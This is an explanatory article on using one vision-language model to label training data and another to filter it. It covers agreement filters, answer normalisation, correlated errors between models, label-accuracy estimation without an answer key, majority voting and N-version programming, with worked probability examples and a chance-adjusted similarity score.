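# Using one AI model to label training data and another to filter it

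## How one model labels and another filters

For many tasks, machine-learning models need training examples that come with correct answers. In visual question answering, an example consists of an image, a question about it and the answer. Until a few years ago, people wrote most of these answers. Now a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video together with text and answers in text, often writes both the question and the answer. This model is the labeller, and a second model, the checker, filters the pairs before they enter the training set. The labeller's answer is called a pseudo-label because it is treated as correct in training although nobody has confirmed it. An agreement filter keeps a pseudo-label only if the labeller and checker, or a set number of models, give the same answer.

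Cost is the main reason for giving the work to models. In *Q: How to Specialize Large Vision-Language Models to Data-Scarce VQA Tasks?*, Khan, BG and colleagues (2023) noted that human annotation for specialised subjects is often prohibitively expensive, while unlabelled images are cheap. In *Text-VQA Aug*, Joshi, Mishra and Gopalakrishnan (2025) used an automated pipeline to produce about 72,000 question-answer pairs on 44,000 images, with questions about writing in photographs, such as shop signs. The best-known human-annotated set for the same task has about 45,000 pairs on 28,000 images.

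Unfiltered pseudo-labels can be poor. Khan and colleagues checked 100 of theirs by hand and estimated that between 60% and 79% of the answers were correct. Accuracy was highest for simple object identification and lowest for questions that needed outside knowledge. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but a set of a million labels that is 95% correct still contains 50,000 wrong ones.

### One image through the pipeline

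The labeller receives an image, sometimes with a caption, and a prompt asking for questions that a viewer could answer from the picture alone. The prompt for *MHPR*, a dataset about people in images (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), rules out outside knowledge, subjective judgement and ambiguous references. Each question in the dataset also has a tag for the kind of answer it expects, such as yes or no, a number or a short phrase. Given a photograph of a market stall, for example, a labeller might write "How many crates are on the table?" and the answer "three".

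The checker then receives the image and the question but not the label. If the label is "three" and the checker replies "Answer: 3.", a program has to normalise both before it can match them. *Read Together, Answer Apart* (2026) uses a typical set of steps to grade answers against a reference. It puts all characters into one standard form and into lower case, strips answer prefixes, articles and punctuation, maps synonyms for a colour to one name, and turns number words into digits. The prompt can also prevent some mismatches in wording. In the same paper, colour questions come with a list of eleven permitted colours, and counting questions ask for digits.

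Normalisation turns both answers into "3", so the filter keeps the item. On another question, "How many people are in the background?", the labeller answers "5" and the checker "4", which normalisation cannot reconcile. The pipeline can drop the item, or it can use consensus relabelling, which means collecting more answers, from other models or from repeated runs of one model, and storing the most frequent one. It can also send the item to a person, as Wang, Jiang and colleagues do with every question on which their three answering models do not agree exactly.

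Pipelines differ in what they show human checkers. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), annotators saw the image, the question and the model's proposed answer. They marked the answer right or wrong, rated their own confidence and wrote a correction if needed. The pipeline grouped the answers by meaning and took the largest group. Annotators agreed with one another on 98.3% of items, though seeing the proposed answer first may have swayed them all towards it. A stricter standard is a gold set, a sample that people label without seeing any model's answer.

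### What the filter keeps and what it loses

The table follows ten invented questions about the stall through a filter with one checker and exact matching after normalisation.

| Item | Question | Labeller | Checker | Truth | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Number of crates? | three | 3 | 3 | keeps |
| 2 | Colour of the apron? | grey | gray | grey | keeps |
| 3 | Is the awning open? | yes | yes | yes | keeps |
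| 4 | Fruit in the front crate? | oranges | oranges | oranges | keeps |
| 5 | What is on the seller's head? | cap | cap | cap | keeps |
| 6 | Hand holding the bag? | left | left | right | keeps |
| 7 | What is the seller holding? | paper bag | paper sack | paper bag | drops |
| 8 | People in the background? | 5 | 4 | 5 | drops |
| 9 | Word on the sign? | fresh | fish | fish | drops |
| 10 | Colour of the van? | blue | green | green | drops |

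Seven of the ten labels were correct before filtering. The keep rate, the share of all candidate labels that pass, is 6 out of 10, or 60%. Label precision, the share of kept labels that are correct, is 5 out of 6, or 83%. Recall of correct labels, the share of correct labels that survive, is 5 out of 7, or 71%. The filter raised the share of correct labels from 70% to 83% but discarded two correct ones. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call this kind of improvement verifier gain, which is the precision of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of the model that wrote them. Here it is 13 percentage points.

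The figures for the same ten items would differ under other rules. If a matching step treated "paper bag" and "paper sack" as the same answer, the filter would keep item 7, and precision and recall would both rise to 86%. If instead a third model agreed with the checker on every item and the pipeline replaced each label with the majority answer, items 9 and 10 would become correct and item 8 would become wrong. The pipeline would then keep all ten items, eight of them correct. Item 6 would be wrong under all these rules.

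The pipeline's logs are enough to calculate its keep rate. Precision and recall also require the "Truth" column, which in practice somebody has to fill in for a sample of items. A high keep rate can't replace these measures, because it may mean either that the labeller is accurate or that the checker accepts labels whether or not they are correct.

### Random and systematic errors

If the labeller misread the sign in item 9 by bad luck, and would have read "fish" on most other runs, that is a random error, which varies between samples and between models. A systematic error recurs. Wang, Jiang and colleagues describe a case where an athlete strikes a ball with the right foot, but the ball is on the left side of the picture and the model answers "left foot". A model that confuses the athlete's viewpoint with the viewer's will tend to do so on the next run too, and a second model with the same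 weakness will confirm the answer.

Repeated sampling of one model therefore helps against random errors, while a different model can also expose a systematic error that only the labeller makes. If both models give the same wrong answer, as on item 6, an agreement filter passes it as correct. *Trust but Verify* (2026), which has one model challenge another's answers, distinguishes slips in reasoning from answers that rest on a confident but wrong prior belief. A verifier can catch a slip by asking how one step follows from the last, even without knowing the answer. A wrong prior belief is harder to catch because there is no faulty step to find. The paper also treats giving the same answer when resampled as a weaker sign of confidence than surviving such challenges.

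Checkers also differ systematically in how strict they are. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), three frontier models judged the same statements and passed 63.5%, 53.6% and 41.7% of them. The benchmark's analysis attributes the disagreement to consistent differences in strictness rather than symmetric noise. Swapping one checker for another can therefore change the keep rate substantially, even when the labels stay the same.

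### Where the method comes from

Classifiers were used to label training data for each other before language models existed. In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, Blum and Mitchell (1998) trained two classifiers to identify the home pages of university courses, one using the words on each page and the other using the words of the links pointing to it. They started from 12 labelled pages. In each round, each classifier labelled the pages it was most confident about, and both then trained on the enlarged set. The combined classifier had an error rate of 5.0%, against 11.1% when trained on the 12 labelled pages alone. Their proof assumed that the two views of a page, its own words and the words of its links, are independent once the true class is fixed, so that mistakes based on one view look like random noise from the other. They doubted that real web pages fully meet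 this condition, and a labeller and a checker that look at the same image are even further from meeting it.

Alberti, Andor and colleagues (2019), in *Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency*, applied answer comparison to synthetic questions about text. One model picked an answer from a passage, a second wrote a question to fit it, and a third answered the question from the passage. The filter kept the item if the two answers matched. It kept 2.4 million items from 8 million passages (30%) with one set of models and 3.2 million (40%) with another. In a small hand check, 39% of 46 kept items were correct, compared with 16% of 44 discarded ones. If those rates hold for the full set, the filter raised precision from about a quarter to 39% but lost between 38% and 49% of the correct items. Training on the filtered items still worked better than training on unfiltered ones.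 *Improved Synthetic Training for Reading Comprehension* (2020) proposed using a different and preferably stronger model as the checker, whereas *Can LLMs Augment Low-Resource Reading Comprehension Datasets?* (2023) had GPT-4 answer its own questions a second time.

*BLIP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) pairs a captioner with a filter that judges whether a text matches its picture. Both began as copies of one model and were then trained separately on captions that people had written. The filter rejected 25% of captions when the two were separate but only 8% when they shared parameters, and models trained on the resulting data did worse in the second case. Li and colleagues put this down to confirmation bias. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) uses only one model. The method samples the model several times on a question,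 lets it reason differently each time, and takes the most frequent final answer. With 40 samples, the accuracy of the largest model tested rose from 56.5% to 74.4% on a set of school mathematics problems. The share of samples that agreed also tracked accuracy closely, which made agreement an attractive measure of confidence for questions without a known answer.

### The design choices

The checker in the market-stall example answered the question afresh. Many pipelines instead show the checker the label and ask whether it is right. Joshi and colleagues use the language model that wrote the question, which reads a model-written description of the image and returns "Right" or "Wrong". It never sees the image, so it can miss mistakes that come from the description. Asking for a verdict is convenient when many different answers are acceptable, because the checker doesn't have to produce a second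 answer for comparison, but models that judge a shown answer are prone to accept it. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 language models judge feedback on students' programs, about 7.5% of which was invalid. Most models recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the invalid. A filter that kept 96% of the valid feedback and removed 25% of the invalid would raise the valid share only from 92.5% to about 94%. One model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback, but it also rejected about one valid item in six. A checker that answers afresh has no proposed answer to accept, though it can still make the same mistake as the labeller.

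Lu and colleagues tested whether the checker should be the same model as the labeller, using text problems and checkers that judged an answer they were shown. Across 37 models and nine benchmarks, verifier gain was smallest when a model checked its own answers, slightly larger within a family of related models, and largest between families. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to pass wrong answers from themselves or related models. Self-checking can also reject correct labels. When Khan and colleagues turned a model's own captions into yes-or-no questions, a version of the same model rejected between 5% and 15% of them, although many of the captions were correct. Using a checker from a different family reduces the overlap in errors but does not remove it. *Grading the Graders* (2026) classes another language model's answer as external but not independent,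 because the two models share the mechanism that produces errors.

A pipeline can also use a committee of models. If all members must agree to keep an item, each new member can only lower the keep rate, and the items kept tend to be the easy questions. A majority rule keeps more but lets the majority's mistakes through. Jain and colleagues studied 14 judges and found that a simple majority vote caught only 19.2% of invalid feedback. Rejecting an item when at least four judges objected caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of valid feedback, but they needed human labels to find that threshold.

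Adding judges to a jury helps little if they make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured the correlation between votes in juries built from a single model, where a correlation of 1 would make every extra vote redundant. It was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that the choice of model was the biggest source of disagreement between judges. Groups whose judges also differed in other settings, such as the prompt, were less biased than groups of the same size whose judges did not.

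When the models disagree, dropping the item cannot add a new wrong label to the set, but it tilts the set towards questions that are already easy for models. Wang, Jiang and colleagues note that their main training set had many easy cases and few hard ones, and they built a second set of harder questions to compensate. They do not attribute the imbalance to the filter. For captions, they replace conflicting details instead of dropping the image. Three VLMs describe each image, and a language model sorts the descriptions into attributes such as clothing and action and lists the conflicts. It then replaces each conflicting value with the one that most descriptions give, or relies on visual cues if there is no majority. This keeps the image in the training set, but two wrong descriptions can override a correct one.

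The last choice is how to decide whether two answers match. Exact matching is predictable and takes little compute, but it rejects many correct answers. *TinyV* (2025) collects cases from mathematics in which a rule rejected a correct answer because it was missing a space or wrote infinity without a plus sign. In *General-Reasoner* (2025), a rule-based matcher accepted 22.2% of the answers that a strong model had judged correct, while a model trained for matching accepted 78.7%.

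A common compromise is to apply the rules first and pass the unresolved pairs to a model that judges meaning. In *Read Together, Answer Apart*, that judge receives only text and can return "unsure". *VisualNeedle* (2026) also gives its judge the image. People audited 1,800 of its automatic gradings and disagreed with 64. In 61 of those, the automatic procedure had accepted a wrong answer. Free-text self-consistency needs a similar judgement of which samples count as the same answer. *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026) had a model group sets of five answers by meaning and score how far they agreed. The model's scores matched those of two experts exactly in 66% of cases and came within one point in 91%.

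## What agreement between two models proves, in probability

An agreement filter with one checker keeps a label if both models are right or if both give the same wrong answer. Label precision is therefore

precision = P(both right) / (P(both right) + P(same wrong answer)),

where P is the probability over all candidate questions. The denominator is the agreement rate, which is also the filter's keep rate. How it divides into right and wrong answers depends on how often the two models fail together and how often they then choose the same wrong answer.

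### Two models that are each 80% accurate

Suppose a labeller and a checker each get 80% of a set of four-option questions right, and their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one gives no information about whether the other is wrong. Both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of questions and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If the three wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, two wrong models pick the same one a third of the time, or on 1.3% of all questions. The models then agree on 65.3% of questions, and the precision of the kept labels is 64 / 65.3 = 98.0%. The labeller is wrong on 20% of all questions, and the filter keeps wrong labels on only 1.3%, so it removes 93% of the wrong labels.

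If the models have the same accuracies but share weaknesses, they might both be wrong on 12% of questions and choose the same wrong option in 60% of those cases. Each model is then wrong alone on 8% of questions, so both are right on 72%. They give the same wrong answer on 0.6 × 12% = 7.2% of questions. Agreement rises to 79.2%, precision falls to 90.9%, and the filter now catches only 64% of the wrong labels.

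Out of 100,000 candidates, the second pair passes 7,200 wrong labels, while the independent pair passes about 1,300. Anyone who looked only at the keep rate would still prefer the second pair. It also keeps more of the correct labels, 90% against 80%, because its checker is more often right when the labeller is right.

The number of possible wrong answers also affects how much agreement proves. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong always agree. If the models are independent and each is 80% accurate, 94.1% of the labels they agree on would be correct. With ten options, and the nine wrong ones equally likely to be chosen, the figure would be 99.3%. Accidental matches are rarer still when the answer is a long number or a free phrase, so two models that give the same wrong answer to such a question probably have a common reason for it.

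### What the agreement rate leaves open

A third pair of models agrees as often as the second. Its errors are independent, and each model is about 88.8% accurate.

| Pair of models | Both right | Same wrong answer | Agreement | Precision | Wrong labels caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% accurate, independent errors | 64.0% | 1.3% | 65.3% | 98.0% | 93% |
| 80% accurate, shared errors | 72.0% | 7.2% | 79.2% | 90.9% | 64% |
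| 88.8% accurate, independent errors | 78.8% | 0.4% | 79.2% | 99.5% | 96% |

The last two pairs would each keep 79,200 of 100,000 labels. About 420 of those would be wrong for one pair and 7,200 for the other.

Measuring both models' accuracy on a gold set narrows the range of possible precision but doesn't always determine it exactly. If two models are known to be 80% accurate and agree on 79.2% of four-option questions, precision could be anywhere from 87.9%, if they choose the same wrong option every time both are wrong, to 100%, if they never do. On yes-or-no questions, the two accuracies and the agreement rate determine precision exactly, because two wrong answers always match.

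### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a way to estimate error rates without a gold set. It considers patient records in which several observers may report the same fact differently and nobody knows the true answer. The method starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority's view, and uses it to estimate how often each observer gives each possible answer for a given true answer. It then uses those error rates to improve the guess, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle. The method assumes that observers err independently once the true answer is fixed.

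*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, 2014) uses the rates at which yes-or-no classifiers agree to estimate their accuracy. Two classifiers agree at a rate of 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂, where e₁ and e₂ are their error rates and e₁₂ is the rate at which both err. If their errors are independent, e₁₂ equals e₁ × e₂, but that still leaves one equation with two unknowns. Adding a third classifier with independent errors gives three agreement rates and three unknown error rates, which is enough for an exact solution. For example, agreement rates of 74%, 66% and 62% imply accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement rates, so the method also has to assume that every classifier does better than chance.

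The formula's accuracy estimates can be badly wrong if the models share errors. If three models are each 80% accurate on yes-or-no questions, and every pair is wrong together on 12% of them, then each pair agrees 84% of the time and the formula gives an accuracy of 91.2% for all three.

Adding classifiers doesn't remove the difficulty. Without independence, N classifiers have 2^N − 1 unknown error rates, one for each classifier and one for each combination that might err together. The agreement rates give N fewer equations than there are unknowns. Platanios and colleagues therefore chose the solution with the least dependence between errors among all those that fit. They tested this on four classifiers that sorted noun phrases into categories such as "river", each using different features of the phrase or the text around it. The estimated error rates were within 0.49 percentage points of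 the true ones on average. The exact formula, applied to three of the classifiers, was off by 2.82 points and sometimes returned impossible error rates. On a second task, which used brain scans, the new method was off by 4.36 points with eight classifiers and by 10.97 with four.

Preferring the least dependent solution works only if the models' real errors are close to it. For the three 80% accurate models, it would still return 91.2%, because independent models with 91.2% accuracy would produce exactly the same agreement rates. A later paper with the same main title (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) also used logical constraints between categories, such as the rule that nothing can belong to two mutually exclusive ones. A pipeline whose questions about images are unrelated has few such constraints to use.

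The independence assumption is unlikely to hold for language models because, as Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) point out in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, they share training corpora, synthetic data and alignment procedures. The paper shows that if errors may depend on one another in any way, any pattern of votes from a panel of models is consistent with every true share of positive items from 0 to 100%. This is because the panel might vote the same way on positive and negative items, so that its votes carry no information about the truth. Assuming that positive items attract at least as many positive votes as negative items do doesn't help, because the two numbers could still be equal.

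Outside measurements of the models help, and Chen and colleagues derive the resulting bounds. Suppose a checker accepts 79.2% of labels and is known from a gold set to accept at least 85% of correct labels and reject at least 60% of wrong ones. The accepted labels must include at least 85% of all correct ones, so at most 79.2 / 85 = 93.2% of the unfiltered labels can be correct. The rejected 20.8% must include at least 60% of all wrong ones, so at most 20.8 / 60 = 34.7% can be wrong. Between 65.3% and 93.2% of the unfiltered labels are therefore correct. Recording which model gave which verdict also helps. In an application to toxic text with three models, it roughly halved the width of the range compared with only counting votes.

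More data of the same kind would not narrow these bounds much, because the uncertainty doesn't come from a small sample. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows this for the related problem of separating a judge's bias from the quality of the texts it compares. Increasing the data to as many as 6,320 comparisons did not make the two separable, but choosing different things to compare did.

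Another approach, used in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026), is to model the dependence between judges explicitly. According to the paper, most extensions of Dawid and Skene's method add features such as item difficulty but still assume conditional independence. Modeling the dependence relaxes that assumption, which is the one most likely to fail, but the result by Chen and colleagues implies that any estimate made without outside labels must still assume something about the form of the dependence.

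### Which correct labels disappear

An agreement filter's tilt towards easy questions can be steep, because a correct label survives only if the checker is right as well.

Suppose 80% of the questions are easy and 20% are hard. Both models are right on 90% of the easy questions and 40% of the hard ones, which again makes them 80% accurate overall. Within each group, their errors are independent and the three wrong options are equally attractive. The filter keeps 90% of the correct labels on easy questions but only 40% of those on hard ones. Hard questions make up 20% of the candidates but only 8% of the kept set. Overall precision is 96.2%, but only 57% of the kept labels on hard questions are correct, and hard questions account for nine tenths of the wrong labels kept.

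A checker with a systematic weakness does more damage. If it miscounts every crowd of more than ten people, it removes every correct label for those crowds and keeps only the labels where the labeller made the same mistake.

The example also shows why two models' errors can be correlated even if the models share no training data. Within each group, the models err independently. Over the whole set, however, both are wrong on 8% of questions because the same questions are hard for both. If their errors were independent over the whole set, their overall accuracy would imply 4%.

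### Majorities and the effective number of voters

The standard argument for asking more models is a theorem that Condorcet published in 1785. If an odd number of voters answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right more than half the time, the majority becomes more accurate as voters are added, and its accuracy approaches 100%. With voters who are each 80% accurate, the majority is right 89.6% of the time for three voters, 94.2% for five and 98.0% for nine. If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. With nine voters who are each 40% accurate, the majority is right only 26.7% of the time.

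Correlated errors reduce the benefit of combining votes. Let ρ be the correlation between two models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models are wrong on exactly the same questions. If every pair of models has the same ρ, the average of n votes has the same variance as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. This effective number of voters approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ as n grows.

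| Correlation ρ | 3 models | 9 models | 100 models | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

The two 80% accurate models with shared errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that level, even a hundred models carry only about as much information as two independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine models from seven families on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent voters. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent voters of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Combining the votes with Dawid and Skene's method or accuracy-weighted voting closed at most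 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters.

The effective number describes how much the average vote varies, but how often the majority is right also depends on how the errors are shared. Suppose that on half of all yes-or-no questions, every model gives the same answer, which is right 80% of the time. On the other half, they answer independently, again with 80% accuracy. The correlation is 0.5. A majority of nine models is right 89.0% of the time, and adding more models can't raise this above 90%, because all of them are wrong on one question in ten.

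In this example, a filter that requires unanimity can lose precision as models are added. With two models, 85.7% of the answers it keeps are right, but with nine, only 82.4% are. The extra models cause the filter to discard many correct answers on questions they answer independently, but they all repeat a shared error, so the filter still keeps it. A measure of disagreement cannot flag shared errors either. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes that vote entropy, which measures how evenly a panel is split, is zero for any unanimous panel, whether it is right or wrong.

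### Repeated samples from one model

Self-consistency replaces the panel with repeated samples from one model. The samples for a given question can be independent and still mislead, because they all come from the same distribution of answers. Taking more samples identifies the model's most probable answer more reliably, but that answer may still be wrong.

Suppose a model answers a four-option question correctly 30% of the time, gives one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, and gives each of the other two 10% of the time. The most frequent answer among 40 samples is right only about 8% of the time, and among 100 samples about 1%, so relabelling by consensus would make the label wrong almost every time. Keeping a label only when two samples agree would also reduce accuracy. This filter would keep 36% of the labels on this question, and only 25% of those would be correct, compared with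 30% before filtering.

The correct answer only has to be more frequent than any single wrong one; it doesn't need an absolute majority. If the model gave the correct answer 40% of the time and each wrong answer 20% of the time, more sampling would make it nearly certain that the most common answer was correct.

Tong, Hou and colleagues state a weaker condition in *Diversity Matters*. They say majority voting approaches perfect accuracy if predictions are independent and accuracy exceeds 1/K on questions with K options. The example meets this condition, since 30% is more than one in four, but majority voting still fails. The rule holds if the wrong answers are equally likely, but a model with a systematic bias gives one wrong answer more often than the others.

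Their experiments sampled seven open VLMs 16 times on each question in six multiple-choice benchmarks. When the models answered directly, most samples were identical and voting often raised scores by less than one percentage point. When the models reasoned first, voting raised scores by 2 to 4 points on average. Voting helped most for the models whose samples were least correlated. High agreement between repeated answers may therefore mean only that a model's outputs vary little.

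### The classic test of independence

Software engineers faced the same problem decades earlier. In N-version programming, several teams write programs to one specification, and the system uses the output that most of the programs give. Some engineers also proposed running two versions on many test inputs and treating the output as correct whenever the versions agreed, so they would not have to work out the correct results separately. This was effectively an agreement filter, and it relied on the belief that separately written programs rarely make the same mistake.

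Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that belief. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs to decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch a missile interceptor. They were told not to discuss the task with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, which were different for each program so that the screening would not remove shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

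Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of these, eight failed at once. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) estimates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs. The shared faults Knight and Leveson had found so far all involved programs from both universities, so local teaching could not explain them. For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when precision is limited. Others checked whether three points lay on a line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts.

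Knight and Leveson counted joint failures whether or not the wrong outputs were identical, so a check for agreement could have passed at most 1,255 errors. They still clearly rejected independence for this problem, but they did not claim that the result would hold for every program or that voting was useless.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several former students reacted with hostility. They argued that the programs came from a casual classroom process with too little testing, and that the specification was short and left little room for diversity. Their own experiment with six programs had found only one identical pair among 82 faults removed before acceptance.

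*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* argues that the experiment's programs failed less often than the critics' programs, wherever the critics had reported failure rates. Knight and Leveson had kept their specification short so that programmers could choose their own methods, whereas the critics' 64-page specification prescribed algorithms. The reply adds that counting identical faults doesn't measure how often programs fail together, because different faults can make them fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson found no statistical test of independence in the critics' work. A NASA study of 20 programs, developed by a process close to the critics' own, did test independence and also rejected it.

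The reply also contains figures that favour voting. A single program in the 1986 experiment failed on average 0.07% of the time, and a majority of three failed 0.004% of the time, about one seventeenth as often. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, majorities of three would have failed on only about one input in a million, roughly a fortieth as often as they did. Voting therefore helped, but much less than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for systems that must almost never fail, no feasible experiment can establish that versions fail independently, and the arguments for simply assuming it are too weak.

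Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the exercise with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to agents built on 23 models, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the screening. Over a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 times expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the failures came from one geometrical mistake shared by programs from different agents and in different languages.

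Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Over two thirds of the groups never failed. The rest failed on about 416 inputs on average, and none failed on more than 419, although the worst single program failed on 10,469. Voting removed the mistakes that only one program made but left the shared ones.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in a broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, which compared programs by twelve models on 224 problems. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and 27% when the same model wrote all three. Failures also coincided more strongly on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, than on ordinary inputs.

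## How often language models make the same mistakes

Researchers can count how often two models make the same mistake on benchmarks with an answer key, where many models have already answered the same questions. The largest of these studies use multiple-choice text questions.

### Matching answers when both models are wrong

In an early study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) compared the answers of 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of about 12,000 exam questions with up to ten options each. For each pair of models, Bradley counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on the questions both got wrong, of which there were at least 994. Every pair matched more often than random choice among the wrong options would predict, by about three standard deviations or more, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the number of standard deviations grows with the number of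 questions, so it is a poor guide to the size of the overlap.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same answer to a question they both get wrong. It used two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, most with ten options, and Stanford's HELM had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options. On the Hugging Face questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 42.3% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% if they had picked wrong options at random. On HELM, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33.3% at random. All pairs of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM exceeded the random rate.

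Some pairs of models almost always gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of them a vision-language model built on a closely related text model, did so on 97% of the questions they both missed. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 did so on 99.87%, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Both models were wrong on about 22% of all questions. A pipeline that used one to check the other would have had almost no protection against those errors, even though the models came from different companies.

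Two otherwise unrelated models can choose the same wrong answer more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Models may also favour certain answer letters. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, accounted for letter preferences by shuffling each model's wrong answers across questions and counting how many still matched. The comparison covered GPT-4.1 and three Claude models on 46 questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options.

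| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Expected after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The counts are small, and the result for Opus 4.7 could be chance. When Ding reordered the options in a separate test, GPT-4.1's most frequent answer kept the same content on only 56% of questions. Some agreement on multiple-choice tests therefore comes from the layout of the question. But letter preference doesn't seem to be the main cause across models. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that letter preference was the largest shared pattern among 24 models after overall skill, but the pattern depended on a single small model, Llama-3.2-1B.

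If both models make the same mistake, the wrong label passes the filter whatever the cause. But the cause matters for predicting how often this will happen. On multiple-choice questions, models can agree on a wrong answer because they favor the same option letter or because one of the wrong options is tempting. A pipeline that uses free answers has no option letters or listed options, so a rate measured on multiple-choice questions may not apply to it.

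### Company, architecture and accuracy

Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each characteristic of a pair of models adds to the pair's agreement on errors when the others stay fixed. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points, sharing a base architecture added 7.6, and both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average added about 5. On HELM, the same increase in accuracy added 13.5 points, while sharing a developer added only 2.2. Two HELM models that accurate from different companies would therefore agree on more of their errors than two average models from the same company. The characteristics explained 34% of the variation in agreement between pairs on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 61% on HELM.

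This complicates the usual advice to take the checker from another company. Doing so still lowers the share of matching errors a little, but replacing both models with stronger ones can raise it by more. Stronger models also make fewer errors, so the total number of shared mistakes may still fall. Kim and colleagues also note that the measure treats all wrong options as equal, although some are closer to the truth and accurate models may converge on those.

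They also tested what happens when one model's answers serve as the answer key for grading the others. A graded model gains credit for every mistake it shares with the judge and loses credit wherever it is right and the judge is wrong:

inflation = P(same wrong answer) − P(model right, judge wrong).

Language models acting as judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company or family, and underrated stronger ones. This applies to agreement filters because the score a judge gives the labeller is the share of labels the filter keeps. Suppose a labeller is 60% accurate, a checker is 80% accurate, both are wrong on 16% of questions, and they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those. The filter then keeps 65.6% of the labels, which is 5.6 points higher than the labeller's actual accuracy.

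### CAPA, a similarity score that allows for accuracy

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a score that subtracts this expected agreement. They call it CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

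Observed agreement is the chance that one answer drawn from each model would match, averaged over all questions. For each question, this chance is the sum over the options of p₁ × p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models assign to an option. Two models that split 51–49 and 49–51 between two options therefore count as similar, although their top answers differ. If the probabilities are unavailable, the chosen option gets a probability of 1 and the rest get 0.

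Chance agreement describes two independent models with the same average probabilities of a correct answer, a₁ and a₂:

chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × average of 1/(k − 1),

where k is the number of options. The first term is the chance that both are right. The second is the chance that both are wrong and happen to pick the same wrong option, if all wrong options are equally likely. Dividing by 1 − chance agreement puts the result on a scale where 1 means complete agreement, 0 means no more agreement than independent models would show, and negative values mean less.

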